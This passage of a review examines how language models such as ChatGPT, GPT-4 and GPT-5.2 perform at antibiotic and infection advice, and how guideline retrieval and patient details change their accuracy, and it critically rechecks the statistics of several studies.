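Some faults fit none of the three labels. ChatGPT's preference for colistin seems to reflect a problem with its knowledge, or which publications dominate its training data. The next test revealed a different fault, an invented or misrepresented reference.

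### The checklist

The letter also offered a way to test other systems. The University of Liverpool describes it as a checklist of standards that an AI system should meet before anyone considers it for clinical practice. Antonie and colleagues call it a framework for assessing the medical safety of LLMs.

The study's main contribution was to grade safety and consistency separately from drug choice. ChatGPT was strongest at choosing drugs, so many of its answers would have passed a test of drug choice alone. The checklist relied on qualitative judgements and the study covered only eight cases, so hospitals would still have to decide for themselves how many unsafe answers are too many.

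Later groups used their own grading scales. De Vito and colleagues rated accuracy on a six-point scale and completeness on a three-point scale, while Nguyen and colleagues counted how often the advice matched national guidelines. Because differences in score may reflect the different scales, it is difficult to tell from the published results whether a newer model is safer than GPT-3.5.

### Forty real consultations

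A Dutch group soon tested the same model, GPT-3.5, on real cases. Sarink, Bakker and colleagues (2023), in *A study on the performance of ChatGPT in infectious diseases clinical consultation*, compared its advice with that of infection specialists in 40 consultations from early 2023. Fischer (2024) gives the fullest summary, in *2024 Resolution*. Some consultations were requested by another doctor, and others were automatic because bacteria had grown in the patient's blood cultures. The researchers excluded patients who needed more than three consultations, which probably made the test easier because those patients would have included many of the most complicated ones.

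The researchers scored each answer from 1, for incorrect advice, to 5, for full agreement with the specialist. The average was 2.8, just below the middle of the scale, and they called the quality "moderate". The average hides a large difference between types of infection:

| Consultations | Average score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.8 |
| Positive blood culture | 3.3 |
| Bone infection or infected artificial joint | 1.3 |

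The bone and joint answers averaged 1.3 on a scale that starts at 1, so if the researchers gave whole-number scores, at least about two-thirds of these answers must have received the lowest one. The number of such patients was probably small, but the result makes clinical sense. A positive blood culture identifies the organism, which is the most important fact, and much of the advice that follows is in textbooks. With an infected artificial joint, the doctor must decide whether surgeons should clean the joint, replace it in one operation or two, or leave it in place, and the length of treatment depends on that choice. ChatGPT also had difficulty with these questions of source control and duration in the Liverpool test. The review *Can we rely on artificial intelligence to guide antimicrobial therapy?* (AlGain, Marra and colleagues, 2025) includes a separate study in which AI correctly answered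 fewer than 45% of management questions about infected artificial joints.

In the Dutch test of real cases, some of ChatGPT's answers contradicted themselves, and some recommended tests that the patient had already had. Repeating tests wastes time and money more often than it harms anyone, but these recommendations suggest that the advice did not follow from the patient's history. Kufel and colleagues add that ChatGPT often backed correct advice with misrepresented evidence. Doctors who checked the evidence might then reject good advice, while those who did not might come to trust the chatbot's evidence even when its advice was wrong.

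The cases came from real patients, so nobody had designed them around a hidden trap, but someone still had to choose which facts about each patient to give ChatGPT. The score measured agreement with a specialist rather than patient outcomes, so a reasonable plan could lose points for differing from the specialist's.

Antonie and colleagues' review probably merged Sarink's Dutch study with Howard's. It credits Sarink's group with finding that ChatGPT could not separate important from unimportant factors, fell into failure modes and lacked situational awareness, and with proposing a safety framework. The review lists nearly the same findings under Howard. Neither Fischer nor Kufel and colleagues attribute them to the Dutch study, and Kufel's group credits the three deficits to Howard. The review's remark that the Dutch study left out chronic cases does match Fischer's account.

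### How much weight the early tests can bear

Eight cases can show that ChatGPT sometimes gave dangerous advice, but they are too few to estimate how often. The letter also includes no doctors' answers to the same scenarios, so readers cannot tell whether a tired junior doctor at night would have missed the same contraindication or drain.

De Vito and colleagues also objected that the same people wrote the cases, put the questions and graded the answers. Someone who has built a trap into a case knows where to look for the mistake and may mark it more severely than a neutral grader would. The bias could also make grading more lenient, because the writer of an incomplete question may mentally fill in what the answer left out. De Vito's group had blinded experts grade the answers, but members of the research team wrote the questions, so people with expectations about the result still chose the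 cases.

The model is also out of date. OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT in 2024, so these results are not a sound basis for estimating how often a current system gives unsafe advice. The Dutch researchers' average of 2.8 has the same limit. The faults did not disappear with the next model, however. Maillard and colleagues compared GPT-4 with specialists on 44 patients with bloodstream infections and still called its advice "hazardous".

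### Why the three labels lasted

The labels stayed in use longer than the results because later studies kept finding faults that fit them. AlGain and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of AI and antibiotics, six of them on LLMs. They named the same three deficits as the main challenges and reported that their own findings agreed. Gorenshtein and colleagues reviewed 31 studies in 2026 and found that incomplete answers were the most common safety problem. They, too, noted inconsistent reasoning.

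Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern of strengths in newer models. They gave 24 general-practice cases to six LLMs and to a family doctor in each of four countries. Judged against US guidelines, ChatGPT, by then running on GPT-4o, scored 100% for choice of antibiotic and 75% for dose and duration. When the researchers told it the patient was in Ireland and judged its answers against Irish guidelines, it scored 83% for choice and 17% for dose and duration. The doctors, each judged by their own country's guidelines, scored between 50% and 75% for dose and duration. On that measure, ChatGPT matched the best doctor under US guidelines but scored far below all four under Irish ones.

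The labels are also useful because each deficit calls for a different remedy. Poor situational awareness may improve when someone supplies the missing information. Eyre, Corrigan and colleagues, in *An antibiotic chatbot*, tested this approach by giving a model guideline passages to answer from. Better information helps less when a model already has the facts but draws the wrong conclusion. That problem needs a more capable model or a doctor who catches the error. Setting the temperature to zero reduces inconsistency, but if the most probable answer is unsafe, the model will give it more consistently.

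## When patient details or local guidelines are missing

A chatbot can give bad advice because the question left out relevant facts. Some are about the patient, such as the poor kidney function of the woman with the catheter, and only someone who has examined her or read her chart can supply them. Others are local, such as resistance rates and the hospital guideline's first-choice drug. These are the same for every patient there, so a developer can supply them once, in advance.

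### Why a chatbot answers instead of asking

ChatGPT's early tendency to guess when a question was ambiguous, where a specialist would ask for clarification, may come partly from its training. To the people who ranked its replies, a reply containing only a question could seem unhelpful compared with a complete treatment plan, even one based on a guess.

A model can also answer without the missing fact. If nobody has entered the patient's kidney results, it can give a standard adult dose as if it were meant for that patient. On a paper form, an empty box for kidney function would at least show that the results were missing.

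Scenario tests are poorly suited to studying how chatbots handle missing patient details, because researchers usually enter one prompt and grade one reply. A chatbot that asked about the patient's kidney function would score badly in most of these tests, although asking may be the safest response.

### Forty charts, read in part

Rodriguez-Nava, Egoryan and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a large language model for identifying central line-associated bloodstream infections*, measured how missing facts affect a model's judgement of real patients. US hospitals count bloodstream infections caused by central venous catheters. Staff called infection preventionists read the chart of each patient who has such a catheter and bacteria in the blood, and decide whether the bacteria came from the catheter. The doctor treating the woman in the example faces much the same question, because her bacteria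 could have come from the catheter or from a leaking bowel. The preventionists, however, answer it to count infections, not to choose treatment.

The researchers gave GPT-4 the cases of 40 patients whom preventionists at Stanford had already reviewed, 20 with a catheter infection and 20 without. The hospital had cleared this version of GPT-4 for patient data, but it accepted only a limited amount of text, so they pasted in just the blood culture results and the last two progress notes (the doctors' running record) from the days around the infection.

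GPT-4 recognised most of the catheter infections, but it wrongly attributed the bacteria to the catheter in 13 of the 20 patients whose bacteria had another explanation. In 11 of its 17 errors, the deciding fact was missing from the notes GPT-4 was given but recorded elsewhere in the chart. Four of these patients were already infected when they arrived in hospital. In four others, a culture from another part of the body pointed to a different source. In the last three, the notes left out the state of the catheter or signs such as fever and shock. When the researchers added the missing facts, GPT-4 gave the right answer in 10 of the 11 cases.

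| GPT-4 compared with the preventionists | Two notes and blood cultures | Missing facts added in 11 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Catheter infections recognised (sensitivity) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Other patients correctly ruled out (specificity) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Overall agreement | 23 of 40 (57.5%) | 33 of 40 (82.5%) |

The second column probably overstates how well GPT-4 performs. The researchers re-ran only cases it had got wrong, and they already knew which fact would correct each one. They did not re-run the 23 cases it had got right, where a fuller chart might have introduced new errors. The 75% therefore shows how many mistakes the missing facts could explain, not how GPT-4 would do if it read whole charts. The 35% is also imprecise. An exact calculation from 7 of 20 gives a confidence interval of roughly 15% to 59%, so the paper's printed interval of 33.3%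 to 86.5% must be a misprint.

Gorenshtein and colleagues wrongly attribute the rise from 35% to 75% to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages in chosen documents and the model answers from them. Rodriguez-Nava's group did not use RAG, and the improvement came from patient details that they added by hand. A limit on text had prevented them from uploading the official definitions of a catheter infection.

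Those facts take time to collect. The preventionists spent an average of 75 minutes per case, and most reported reading more than five documents. GPT-4 took five minutes, including the researchers' data entry, but it was faster partly because it did not read the rest of the chart.

A later Stanford project put a model inside the electronic record, so nobody had to copy notes into a chat window. In *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to look for surgical wound infections. It missed none and cut manual screening work by 66%. Even with access to the record, its specificity was 69.4%, so it still raised many false alarms. These results can't be compared directly with those of the earlier study because the infection and the model were different.

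Typing more about a patient also raises privacy concerns. Nguyen and colleagues found that all six models they tested repeated a patient's name or initials whenever the case included them, and they warn family doctors never to enter patient details. Repeating a name to the person who typed it is a mild leak. The larger concern is what data the company running the chatbot keeps. A doctor can usually give the age, allergy and kidney results without the name, and a hospital can arrange a secure version, as Stanford did.

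### Complete records, wrong readings

A fuller record helps only if the model reads it correctly. Lorenzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Action*, gave GPT-4o the anonymised records of seven patients treated for sepsis in an infectious disease unit in Vicenza, Italy. The records included admission notes, nursing diaries and discharge letters, all in Italian. They also supplied international guidelines. GPT-4o had to report what the staff had done and judge whether it was appropriate, and an infection specialist did the same to provide the correct answers.

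GPT-4o agreed with the specialist about the antibiotics in all seven cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the specialist had judged all seven treatments appropriate. A program that approved every prescription would have scored just as well. GPT-4o also did not choose any of the drugs, so the result is little evidence of whether it would have prescribed them.

GPT-4o did much worse on isolation, the measures that stop an infection spreading to other patients. All seven patients needed only the standard precautions that staff take with everybody, but in five cases (71%) GPT-4o reported that staff had used contact precautions, such as gowns and gloves for everyone entering the room. It also reported pressure ulcers in two patients who had none, and central venous catheters in two others who had only ordinary drips. The researchers think it made the catheter error by mistaking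 "CV", which the notes used for *catetere vescicale* (urinary catheter), for "CVC" (central venous catheter).

Unneeded gowns waste time and money. Wrongly assuming that a feverish patient has a central catheter is more dangerous, because the doctor may blame the catheter and not look for the real source of infection. None of these errors came from a missing document. Seven records from one hospital cannot show how common they are, though the abbreviation problem probably affects any hospital whose staff write in local shorthand.

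For *Hidden failure modes of large language models in healthcare-associated infection surveillance* (2026), Alzyood, Veldhuis and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 Thinking, a reasoning model, in October 2025 on 70 invented cases with complete, tidy data. They gave it the official US definitions of five hospital infections and tried three prompts. The model classified 78.6% of cases correctly when asked for a plain yes or no, 88.6% when told to list which criteria the case met, and 95.7% when forced to check every rule strictly. The share of uninfected patients it wrongly labelled as infected fell from 33.3% to 7.1%.

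Catheter bloodstream infections were the hardest of the five, with 80.4% correct across the three prompts. In one case, a patient had *Klebsiella*, a gut bacterium, in the blood, along with abdominal pain and a scan that pointed to an abdominal source. GPT-5.1 attributed the infection to the catheter under all three prompts. The same mistake with the woman in the example could lead a doctor to remove the catheter and leave an abscess undrained.

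Some of the other errors would matter less at the bedside. The definitions are meant to help hospitals count infections consistently, and a treating doctor would not follow their cut-offs rigidly. In one case GPT-5.1 diagnosed a urinary infection although the culture had grown slightly fewer bacteria than the definition requires. Many doctors would have treated that patient, but the model had both the bacterial count and the cut-off, and with the plain prompt it did not apply the cut-off. Supplying the missing facts corrects some apparent errors of situational awareness, but others remain because they are errors of inference.

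### A system that asks for what it needs

The models in those studies worked only with the information the researchers gave them. The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is software that directs existing LLMs through a diagnosis step by step and requests information itself. The Korean news site inews24 (2026) describes it as a panel of AI doctors who each propose a diagnosis, then test and debate the proposals before settling on one.

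The company's researchers tested it on a benchmark that imitates a consultation (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, *SDBench*). The system under test receives a short summary that does not give away the diagnosis. At each turn it can ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only when the system asks for it. If the system orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result, which is sensible because a refusal would hint that the test was irrelevant. A third model then scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the true one, and 4 or 5 counts as correct.

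The benchmark also adds up the price of the tests. Without that, a system could close every gap by ordering everything.

The results appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% correctly, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. A version tuned to save money reached 81% on the hard cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the comparison systems.

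Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the physicians were generalists who each worked alone. Real hospitals would send cases this hard to specialists or a team, so the 36% is not what a patient could expect from a good hospital. The result does show that an AI system can collect the facts it needs when its designers make asking questions part of the task. The way the software organises the work explains part of the result. In an earlier version of the research, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), MAI-DxO raised the accuracy of off-the-shelf models by 11 percentage points on average. Those models could also ask questions in the benchmark, so the gain reflects better questions and better weighing of evidence, not simply the ability to ask.

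The comparison has limits for antibiotic decisions. The benchmark scores only the diagnosis, not the treatment. The gatekeeper also replies at once and always has the case file, whereas a confused patient may not know whether she ever reacted to penicillin, and her blood cultures will take a day or more, too long to wait before giving the first antibiotic. Simple questions about allergies, pregnancy, kidney function, catheters and recent antibiotics would most improve the choice of that antibiotic, and an ordinary chatbot could ask them without any orchestration. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

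### The same patient in four countries

A chatbot that knew everything about a patient could still choose the wrong antibiotic if it did not know where the patient was. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of the *Escherichia coli* bacteria behind urinary infections resist a certain antibiotic in one town and 35% resist it in another. If doctors in each town gave the drug to 100 patients with these infections before lab results arrived, the bacteria would resist it in about 10 patients in the first town and 35 in the second. The sensible first choice would therefore differ between the towns, even for patients who look the same.

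Guidelines turn such figures into rules. They also settle questions that have several defensible answers, such as whether to treat for five days or seven. An answer that departs from the local guideline is therefore not always a clinical mistake, but a doctor in that country would have to justify it.

The study by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much a model's advice depends on the country. The researchers used 24 general-practice cases, half of which called for an antibiotic, and named the country in the prompts as Ireland, the UK or Norway. They also ran the cases without a country and marked those answers against US guidelines. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the six models, beside the range for the four family doctors, one from each country.

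| Correct answers | US | UK | Ireland | Norway | The four doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 92–100% | 92–100% | 88–100% | 96% | 96–100% |
| Whether to give an antibiotic | 88–100% | 88–100% | 83–100% | 92–96% | 83–92% |
| Which antibiotic | 50–100% | 50–100% | 58–100% | 50–67% | 58–92% |
| Dose and duration | 0–75% | 8–92% | 0–50% | 0–17% | 50–75% |
| Named some guideline or source | 96–100% | 96–100% | 92–100% | 96–100% | 100% |
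| Named the right one | 29–100% | 4–96% | 4–54% | 0–13% | 100% |

The models diagnosed Norwegian patients as well as American ones and decided about as well whether an antibiotic was needed, since medicine is much the same everywhere on these matters. They failed on the details that national guidelines set, and no model got the dose and duration right in more than 17% of the Norwegian cases. The reported percentages for drug choice and dose all fit a total of 12 cases, the number that needed an antibiotic, so 17% is two cases and each case changes a score by about eight percentage points.

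The last two rows show that for Norway, the models named a source almost every time, but it was the right one in at most three of the 24 cases. A doctor who took a reference as a sign of reliability would nearly always have been misled. Nguyen and colleagues concluded from a measure of text similarity that the models were not hallucinating (producing fluent but false statements). But that measure compares the general meaning of two texts, so one wrong guideline in an otherwise ordinary answer would hardly affect it.

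The researchers suggest that the models had learned mostly from US texts. Language may also have played a part, since the Norwegian guidelines are in Norwegian and all the questions were in English. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Irish guidelines are in English and ChatGPT named the right one in only 8% of the Irish cases, compared with 96% of the British ones. Guidelines from a small country probably make up a small share of the training text, so a model falls back on those of larger neighbours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the Irish cases, with every drug choice right, but it too chose correctly in only half of the Norwegian ones. Typing "the patient is in Norway" was not enough to make any of the models use Norwegian guidance.

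### How retrieval supplies a guideline

A developer can supply missing local guidelines by giving them to the model. Pasting a whole hospital handbook into every question is clumsy, and older models could not accept that much text, so retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) selects the relevant pages. Morales, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing antimicrobial stewardship using a retrieval-augmented generation large language model*, describe each step of a system they built on the antibiotic guide of the Hospital Israelita Albert Einstein in São Paulo.

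The developers first cut the guide into about 250 passages of up to 1,000 characters. A passage might hold the entry for meningitis caused by *Listeria*, which specifies ampicillin, 2 g every four hours, for 21 days. A separate program, an embedding model, then converted each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar vectors, even when they use different words. The developers stored the vectors in a database with the original text and the name of its source guideline. They have to repeat this only when the guideline changes.

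When a doctor types a question, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too. The software compares that vector with each stored passage by cosine similarity. For two vectors A and B, this is

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

where A · B is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |A| and |B| are their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The software picks the passages with the highest scores.

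Finally, the software puts those passages into the prompt, before the doctor's question, with instructions about how to answer. In the São Paulo system, GPT-4 then wrote the reply and cited the protocol it had used. Including the guideline's text in the prompt made its wording far more likely to appear in the answer, without any change to the model.

Each step can fail. If a doctor asks about fever after bowel surgery without mentioning the catheter, the search may return the passages on abdominal infection and miss those on catheter infection. It may also find the right passage but miss the one on kidney failure. If the guideline does not cover the problem, the search will still return the closest match. For such cases, the São Paulo developers gave their chatbot two instructions that can conflict. It was to turn to papers and websites when the protocols lacked an answer, but it was not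 to recommend any drug that the protocols did not cover.

Their test was small, with ten simulated cases and 20 physicians trying the tool. The system retrieved the right protocol in 83% of cases. Ten cases alone cannot produce that figure, so it presumably counts repeated attempts. Several of the researchers work for Munai, a São Paulo company. Their account is more useful as a description of the method than as evidence that it is safe.

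In *Clean & Clear*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2025) at University College London limited the model further, building a chatbot on Llama 3.1 8B that writes no advice. It identifies the topic of the question and returns the numbers of the guideline lines that answer it. The doctor reads those lines in the original wording, so the chatbot cannot invent a dose. On a set of prepared questions about six hospital guidelines, it found every line the researchers considered necessary (100% recall). However, only 43% of the lines it returned were necessary, and for the guideline on hot, swollen joints only 10% were.

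Doctors who tried the London chatbot answered three questions in about 34 seconds, compared with 90 seconds when they searched the hospital's intranet. They also noticed one major omission in 39 answers to fixed questions and another in 16 answers to their own questions, so the perfect recall did not fully carry over to real use. None of the six guidelines covered antibiotics. The method suits questions answered directly in a guideline better than a case like the catheter, where the doctor needs information from several guidelines at once.

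### Oxford's guidelines and a small model

The clearest measurement of what local guidelines add comes from Eyre and colleagues, who connected the antibiotic guidelines of Oxford University Hospitals to gpt-oss-20b, a small model they could run on local computers. The system searched the guidelines using keyword matching and a medical embedding model. They tested it on 200 simulated questions, which another language model marked, and on 66 questions written by people, which at least two infection specialists reviewed.

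The system attempted 186 of the 200 simulated questions, and its answers were fully correct on 162, partly correct on 14 and wrong on 10. Without the guidelines, the same model got 21 of the 186 right. GPT-5.4, a much stronger OpenAI model, was fully correct on 92 of all 200 questions without the guidelines. Its percentage is not directly comparable with the others, which are based on 186 questions.

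| System | Fully correct | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Small model with Oxford guidelines | 162 (87%) | 186 questions it attempted |
| Small model with Oxford guidelines | 162 (81%) | all 200 questions |
| Small model without guidelines | 21 (11%) | 186 questions |
| GPT-5.4 without guidelines | 92 (46%) | all 200 questions |

The fair comparison counts the 14 questions that the small model did not attempt as failures, which puts the small model at 81% and GPT-5.4 at 46%. Even this is harsh on the small model, because leaving a question unanswered is often safer than answering it wrongly.

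The weaker model's 35-percentage-point lead is strong evidence that local guidance matters, but the 54% of GPT-5.4's advice marked incorrect was not necessarily dangerous. "Correct" meant in line with Oxford's guidelines, so GPT-5.4 could lose marks for a regimen that another good hospital recommends, or for a course two days longer than Oxford's. It could not know Oxford's preferences unless they were in its training text. The test shows that a more capable model does not make up for a missing local document.

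The benefit may be much smaller when the guideline is widely published. Gorenshtein and colleagues cite a comparison by Borgonovo's group in which tools that search for sources, such as OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot, answered 94.4% of guideline questions correctly, against 92.9% for general models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap was probably small because the general models had already learned those guidelines. Commercial clinical tools of this type therefore add less to a leading model on well-known guidelines than a hospital's own document does.

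Results were similar on questions written and marked by people. Of the 57 questions that Oxford's guidelines covered, the system answered 46 (81%) fully correctly and 10 partly correctly. A version that answered in several stages got 84% fully correct, about two more answers, and took 15 seconds instead of 12.

The other nine questions were outside the guidelines, and the system identified only five of them as such. Nine questions are too few for a precise rate, but the four failures show that the problem exists. Doctors are most likely to consult a chatbot about unusual patients, whom the guidelines may not cover. Because the search always finds a nearest passage, the model can answer such a question by correctly quoting a real guideline that was written for a different kind of patient. That error is harder to notice than an invented reference, since a doctor who checks the source will find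 that it exists.

Developers can set a minimum similarity score below which the system declines to answer. A high minimum would also make it decline some questions that the guideline answers in different words.

The Oxford system also did worse in complicated cases, such as when the patient had kidney impairment. The guideline gives a standard dose and, often in another place, an adjustment for poor kidney function, so the model has to combine both passages with the patient's test results. If the user supplies the guideline but not the patient's kidney function, the model will copy the standard dose, which is wrong for that patient.

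### What clinicians prescribe with a guideline chatbot

Eyre's group graded the chatbot's answers, while Waldock, Gilchrist and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing quality of antimicrobial prescribing through 'Ask Eolas' (language model)*, graded what clinicians prescribed after using one. Ask Eolas is a RAG tool inside the Eolas Medical app, which gives staff at about 80% of England's hospitals access to their local guidelines. It uses the hospital's own guideline to answer typed questions and links to the relevant section.

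The researchers recruited 45 prescribers at a large London teaching hospital, including consultants, junior doctors, pharmacists and nurses, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 15. All three groups worked through simulated cases on video calls. One group looked up the guidelines as PDF files on the intranet, as staff normally did. Another used the existing app, which arranges the guidelines by body system. The third used Ask Eolas, and decided on a prescription before seeing its recommendation so that they were less likely to copy it.

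A prescription counted as accurate only if the drug, route, dose, duration and attention to local resistance all matched the hospital's guideline. Prescribing nine days instead of ten was an error. With Ask Eolas, 15 of 15 prescriptions were accurate, compared with 9 of 15 with the app and 7 of 15 with the PDFs. Most errors in the PDF group were in dose or duration, and they often came from misreading flowcharts or dense text. The models in Nguyen's study got the same details wrong when they had no guideline.

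Waldock and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for both comparisons, but the counts they print give larger values. They used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would split the errors at least this unevenly. All six errors in the comparison between Ask Eolas and the app were in the app group. If the tool made no difference, the probability of this would be C(15, 6) / C(30, 6), or 5,005 / 593,775, which is about 0.0084. Doubling it to allow for the opposite result gives p = 0.017. The same calculation for the PDFs, with eight errors, gives p = 0.002. Both values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the advantage of Ask Eolas is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the paper reports. The difference between the app and the PDFs, 9 correct against 7, could easily be chance (p is about 0.7).

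Several features of the study favour the tool. The researchers recruited people through the app's own mailing list, and they acknowledge that such motivated users may be a best case. They wrote the cases with the hospital's infection and stewardship leaders so that the guideline would fit them. The paper describes a final round of complex cases, with resistant bacteria and failed treatments, but its discussion calls the cases non-complex. No case tested the tool where the guideline does not apply, which is where the Oxford system was weakest. The authors list university and hospital affiliations and none with Eolas Medical, the company behind the app, although this does not rule out a financial interest.

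Users were also more confident in their prescriptions with Ask Eolas. Their median confidence was 94 out of 100, compared with 72 with the PDFs and 68 with the app. That confidence was justified in this test, but the tool didn't show how reliable each answer was. The researchers write that it would have benefited from a reliability score, with low-scoring answers going to an expert.

Ask Eolas receives no patient data from the hospital's records. It can give a prescriber the guideline's advice for a catheter infection, but the prescriber still has to notice the catheter and look up the kidney results. Waldock and colleagues see a link to the electronic record as the next critical step. This would save the prescriber from typing in patient details, but the tool would then have to process the kind of notes that GPT-4o misread in Vicenza. There, GPT-4o apparently concluded from two letters in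 a nursing diary that two patients had catheters when they did not.

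## Choosing the drug, the dose and the duration

Even with a full chart and the right guideline, a prescriber has to make a series of decisions, from the diagnosis to when to stop treatment, and these depend on inference. Several groups have graded language models on these decisions one at a time, mostly in patients with bacteria in the blood, and the grades vary widely by decision.

### Forty-four patients in Paris

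In April 2023, Alexis Maillard and colleagues tested GPT-4 on consecutive patients with a first positive blood culture at Cochin Hospital in Paris. Delaunay, Cartau and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Veille bibliographique du RéJIF*. An infection specialist advised on each patient within two days of the positive culture, and the researchers entered the information from that consultation into GPT-4 in a standard form. GPT-4 proposed tests, source control and first antibiotics. On day 3 the researchers added the new results and asked for the rest of the plan, including the definitive antibiotic. Two senior infection physicians who had not treated the patients then compared GPT-4's proposals with the specialists'.

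These conditions favoured GPT-4. A specialist had already picked out the relevant facts, and the researchers excluded patients in palliative care and those whose management the specialists could not agree on. Most infections were common, with *Staphylococcus aureus* accounting for 41% and gut bacteria of the *Escherichia coli* family for 34%.

| Part of GPT-4's plan | Top grade | Acceptable or better |
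|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 26 of 44 (59%) | 38 (86%) |
| Further tests | 13 (30%) | 35 (80%) |
| First antibiotics | 18 (41%) | 28 (64%) |
| Source control | – | 40 (91%) |
| Definitive antibiotics | 16 (36%) | 40 (91%) |
| Whole plan | 1 (2%) | 18 (41%) |

(The printed grades for diagnosis and for tests each add up to 46 patients instead of 44, so some counts in those two rows may be off by one or two.)

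Each row of the table looks tolerable until the last one. Of the 44 whole plans, the graders rated one optimal, 17 satisfactory, 19 inadequate and seven harmful. The explanation is mostly arithmetic, because a patient needs every part of the plan and the failures accumulate. If failures at different steps were unrelated, the share of plans with no unacceptable step would be

0.86 × 0.80 × 0.64 × 0.91 × 0.91 ≈ 0.36

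and the graders accepted 41%. For the top grade, the same calculation with the four known shares is 0.59 × 0.30 × 0.41 × 0.36 ≈ 0.026, or about one patient in 44, which is the number they found. The near match is partly luck, since difficult patients tend to cause trouble at several steps at once. Even so, it shows why a chatbot that is right 80% of the time at each step can still produce a sound plan for fewer than half of its patients.

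The graders called the first antibiotics harmful in one patient and the definitive antibiotics harmful in two, so at most three of the seven harmful plans contained a harmful drug. At least four were dangerous for other reasons, such as a missed diagnosis or a missing test.

Delaunay and colleagues report that GPT-4 never asked for more information, although the prompt told it that it could. In Healio's *Use of chatbot AI ‘hazardous’ without ID consultant input, experts say* (2023), Maillard says that any adviser, human or machine, depends critically on the information provided, and that a chatbot alone cannot yet collect it properly. Karaba reports in *Bug in the Program* that GPT-4 advised consulting an infection specialist for 39% of the patients. The advice was sound, but all of these patients already had an infection specialist.

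Chiu, Sridhar and colleagues in Hong Kong got a similar result with other models in *Generative artificial intelligence models in clinical infectious disease consultations*. They turned the notes of 40 new consultations from late 2023 into tidy written scenarios that included examination findings and test results. They gave each scenario to GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2 and a version of GPT-4 that could search four medical reference books. Three specialists and three trainees rated all 160 answers without knowing which model had written them. They recorded some potential for harm in 63% of the ratings for GPT-4 and 70% for Claude 2, with the other two models in between. These figures include ratings of "minimally harmful", the mildest grade of harm, and only four of the 960 ratings were "severely harmful".

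The reference books did not improve GPT-4's average score, which was 4.12 out of 5 without them and 4.06 with them, a difference well within chance. General handbooks probably contain little that was not already in its training data, whereas a hospital's own guideline does add new information, as the test by Eyre and colleagues showed.

The harm figure also depends heavily on who is grading. Specialists rated about 55% of the answers harmless, while trainees rated about 11% harmless. (The paper gives 27.7% and 5.6% because it divides by all 960 ratings, half of which came from each group.) Specialists may know better which lapses don't matter in practice, but Chiu and colleagues reviewed selected answers and found that specialists had sometimes overlooked contradictory or inaccurate statements. Rates of harmful advice from different panels are therefore hard to compare.

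### The first antibiotic

In Paris, GPT-4 had its lowest share of acceptable answers when choosing the first antibiotic, before the antibiogram was available. Its choice was inadequate or harmful in 16 patients. With the antibiogram, it chose an unacceptable drug in only four patients of 44, though it also seldom chose the best one.

Bohra, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Clinical Expertise and Chat-GPT in the Management of Septic Shock*, also found that GPT-4 did worse than the treating doctors. They judged both against US guidelines on 50 patients with septic shock or severe pneumonia at a hospital in Worcester, Massachusetts. In both illnesses, doctors chose about one more appropriate antibiotic per patient. They also ordered more of the appropriate tests, on average 1.45 more out of four in pneumonia and one more out of three in septic shock. Doctors were better at covering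 MRSA, a strain of *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists most penicillins and related drugs, in septic shock, but the two did not differ significantly in pneumonia. This is a short conference abstract on a small pilot, but GPT-4's shortfall in antibiotics was about the same in both illnesses, and the omitted tests are the same kind of gap that the Paris graders found.

A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, did much better on a different measure. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's recommendations with what doctors had prescribed in 493 admissions to an internal medicine department in Bucharest between 2020 and 2024. Most were older patients with pneumonia caught outside hospital. In February 2026, the researchers gave the model the facts recorded in the first 24 hours of each admission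 and a summary of the hospital's own bacteria and resistance rates, then asked it for a first regimen.

The main outcome was unjustified broad treatment. The researchers looked at three groups of drugs that stewardship teams try to limit: carbapenems such as meropenem, drugs active against the hospital bacterium *Pseudomonas*, and drugs active against MRSA. Using one of these without a reason in the record counted as a violation. For MRSA drugs, the reason was a documented history of carrying MRSA. Signs of severe illness, such as being in intensive care or on a ventilator, and risk factors for resistance, such as a recent hospital stay, could also count as reasons.

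| First 24 hours of treatment | Doctors | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified broad drug (493 admissions) | 84 (17.0%) | 24 (4.9%) |
| Any drug from the three broad groups (493) | 58.6% | 39.6% |
| Regimen active against the organism later found (158) | 97 (61%) | 110 (70%) |

On these figures, GPT-5.2's regimens were narrower yet covered the organism more often, which is the combination stewardship teams want. This goes against the reason doctors usually give for prescribing broadly, which is to avoid missing the bacterium.

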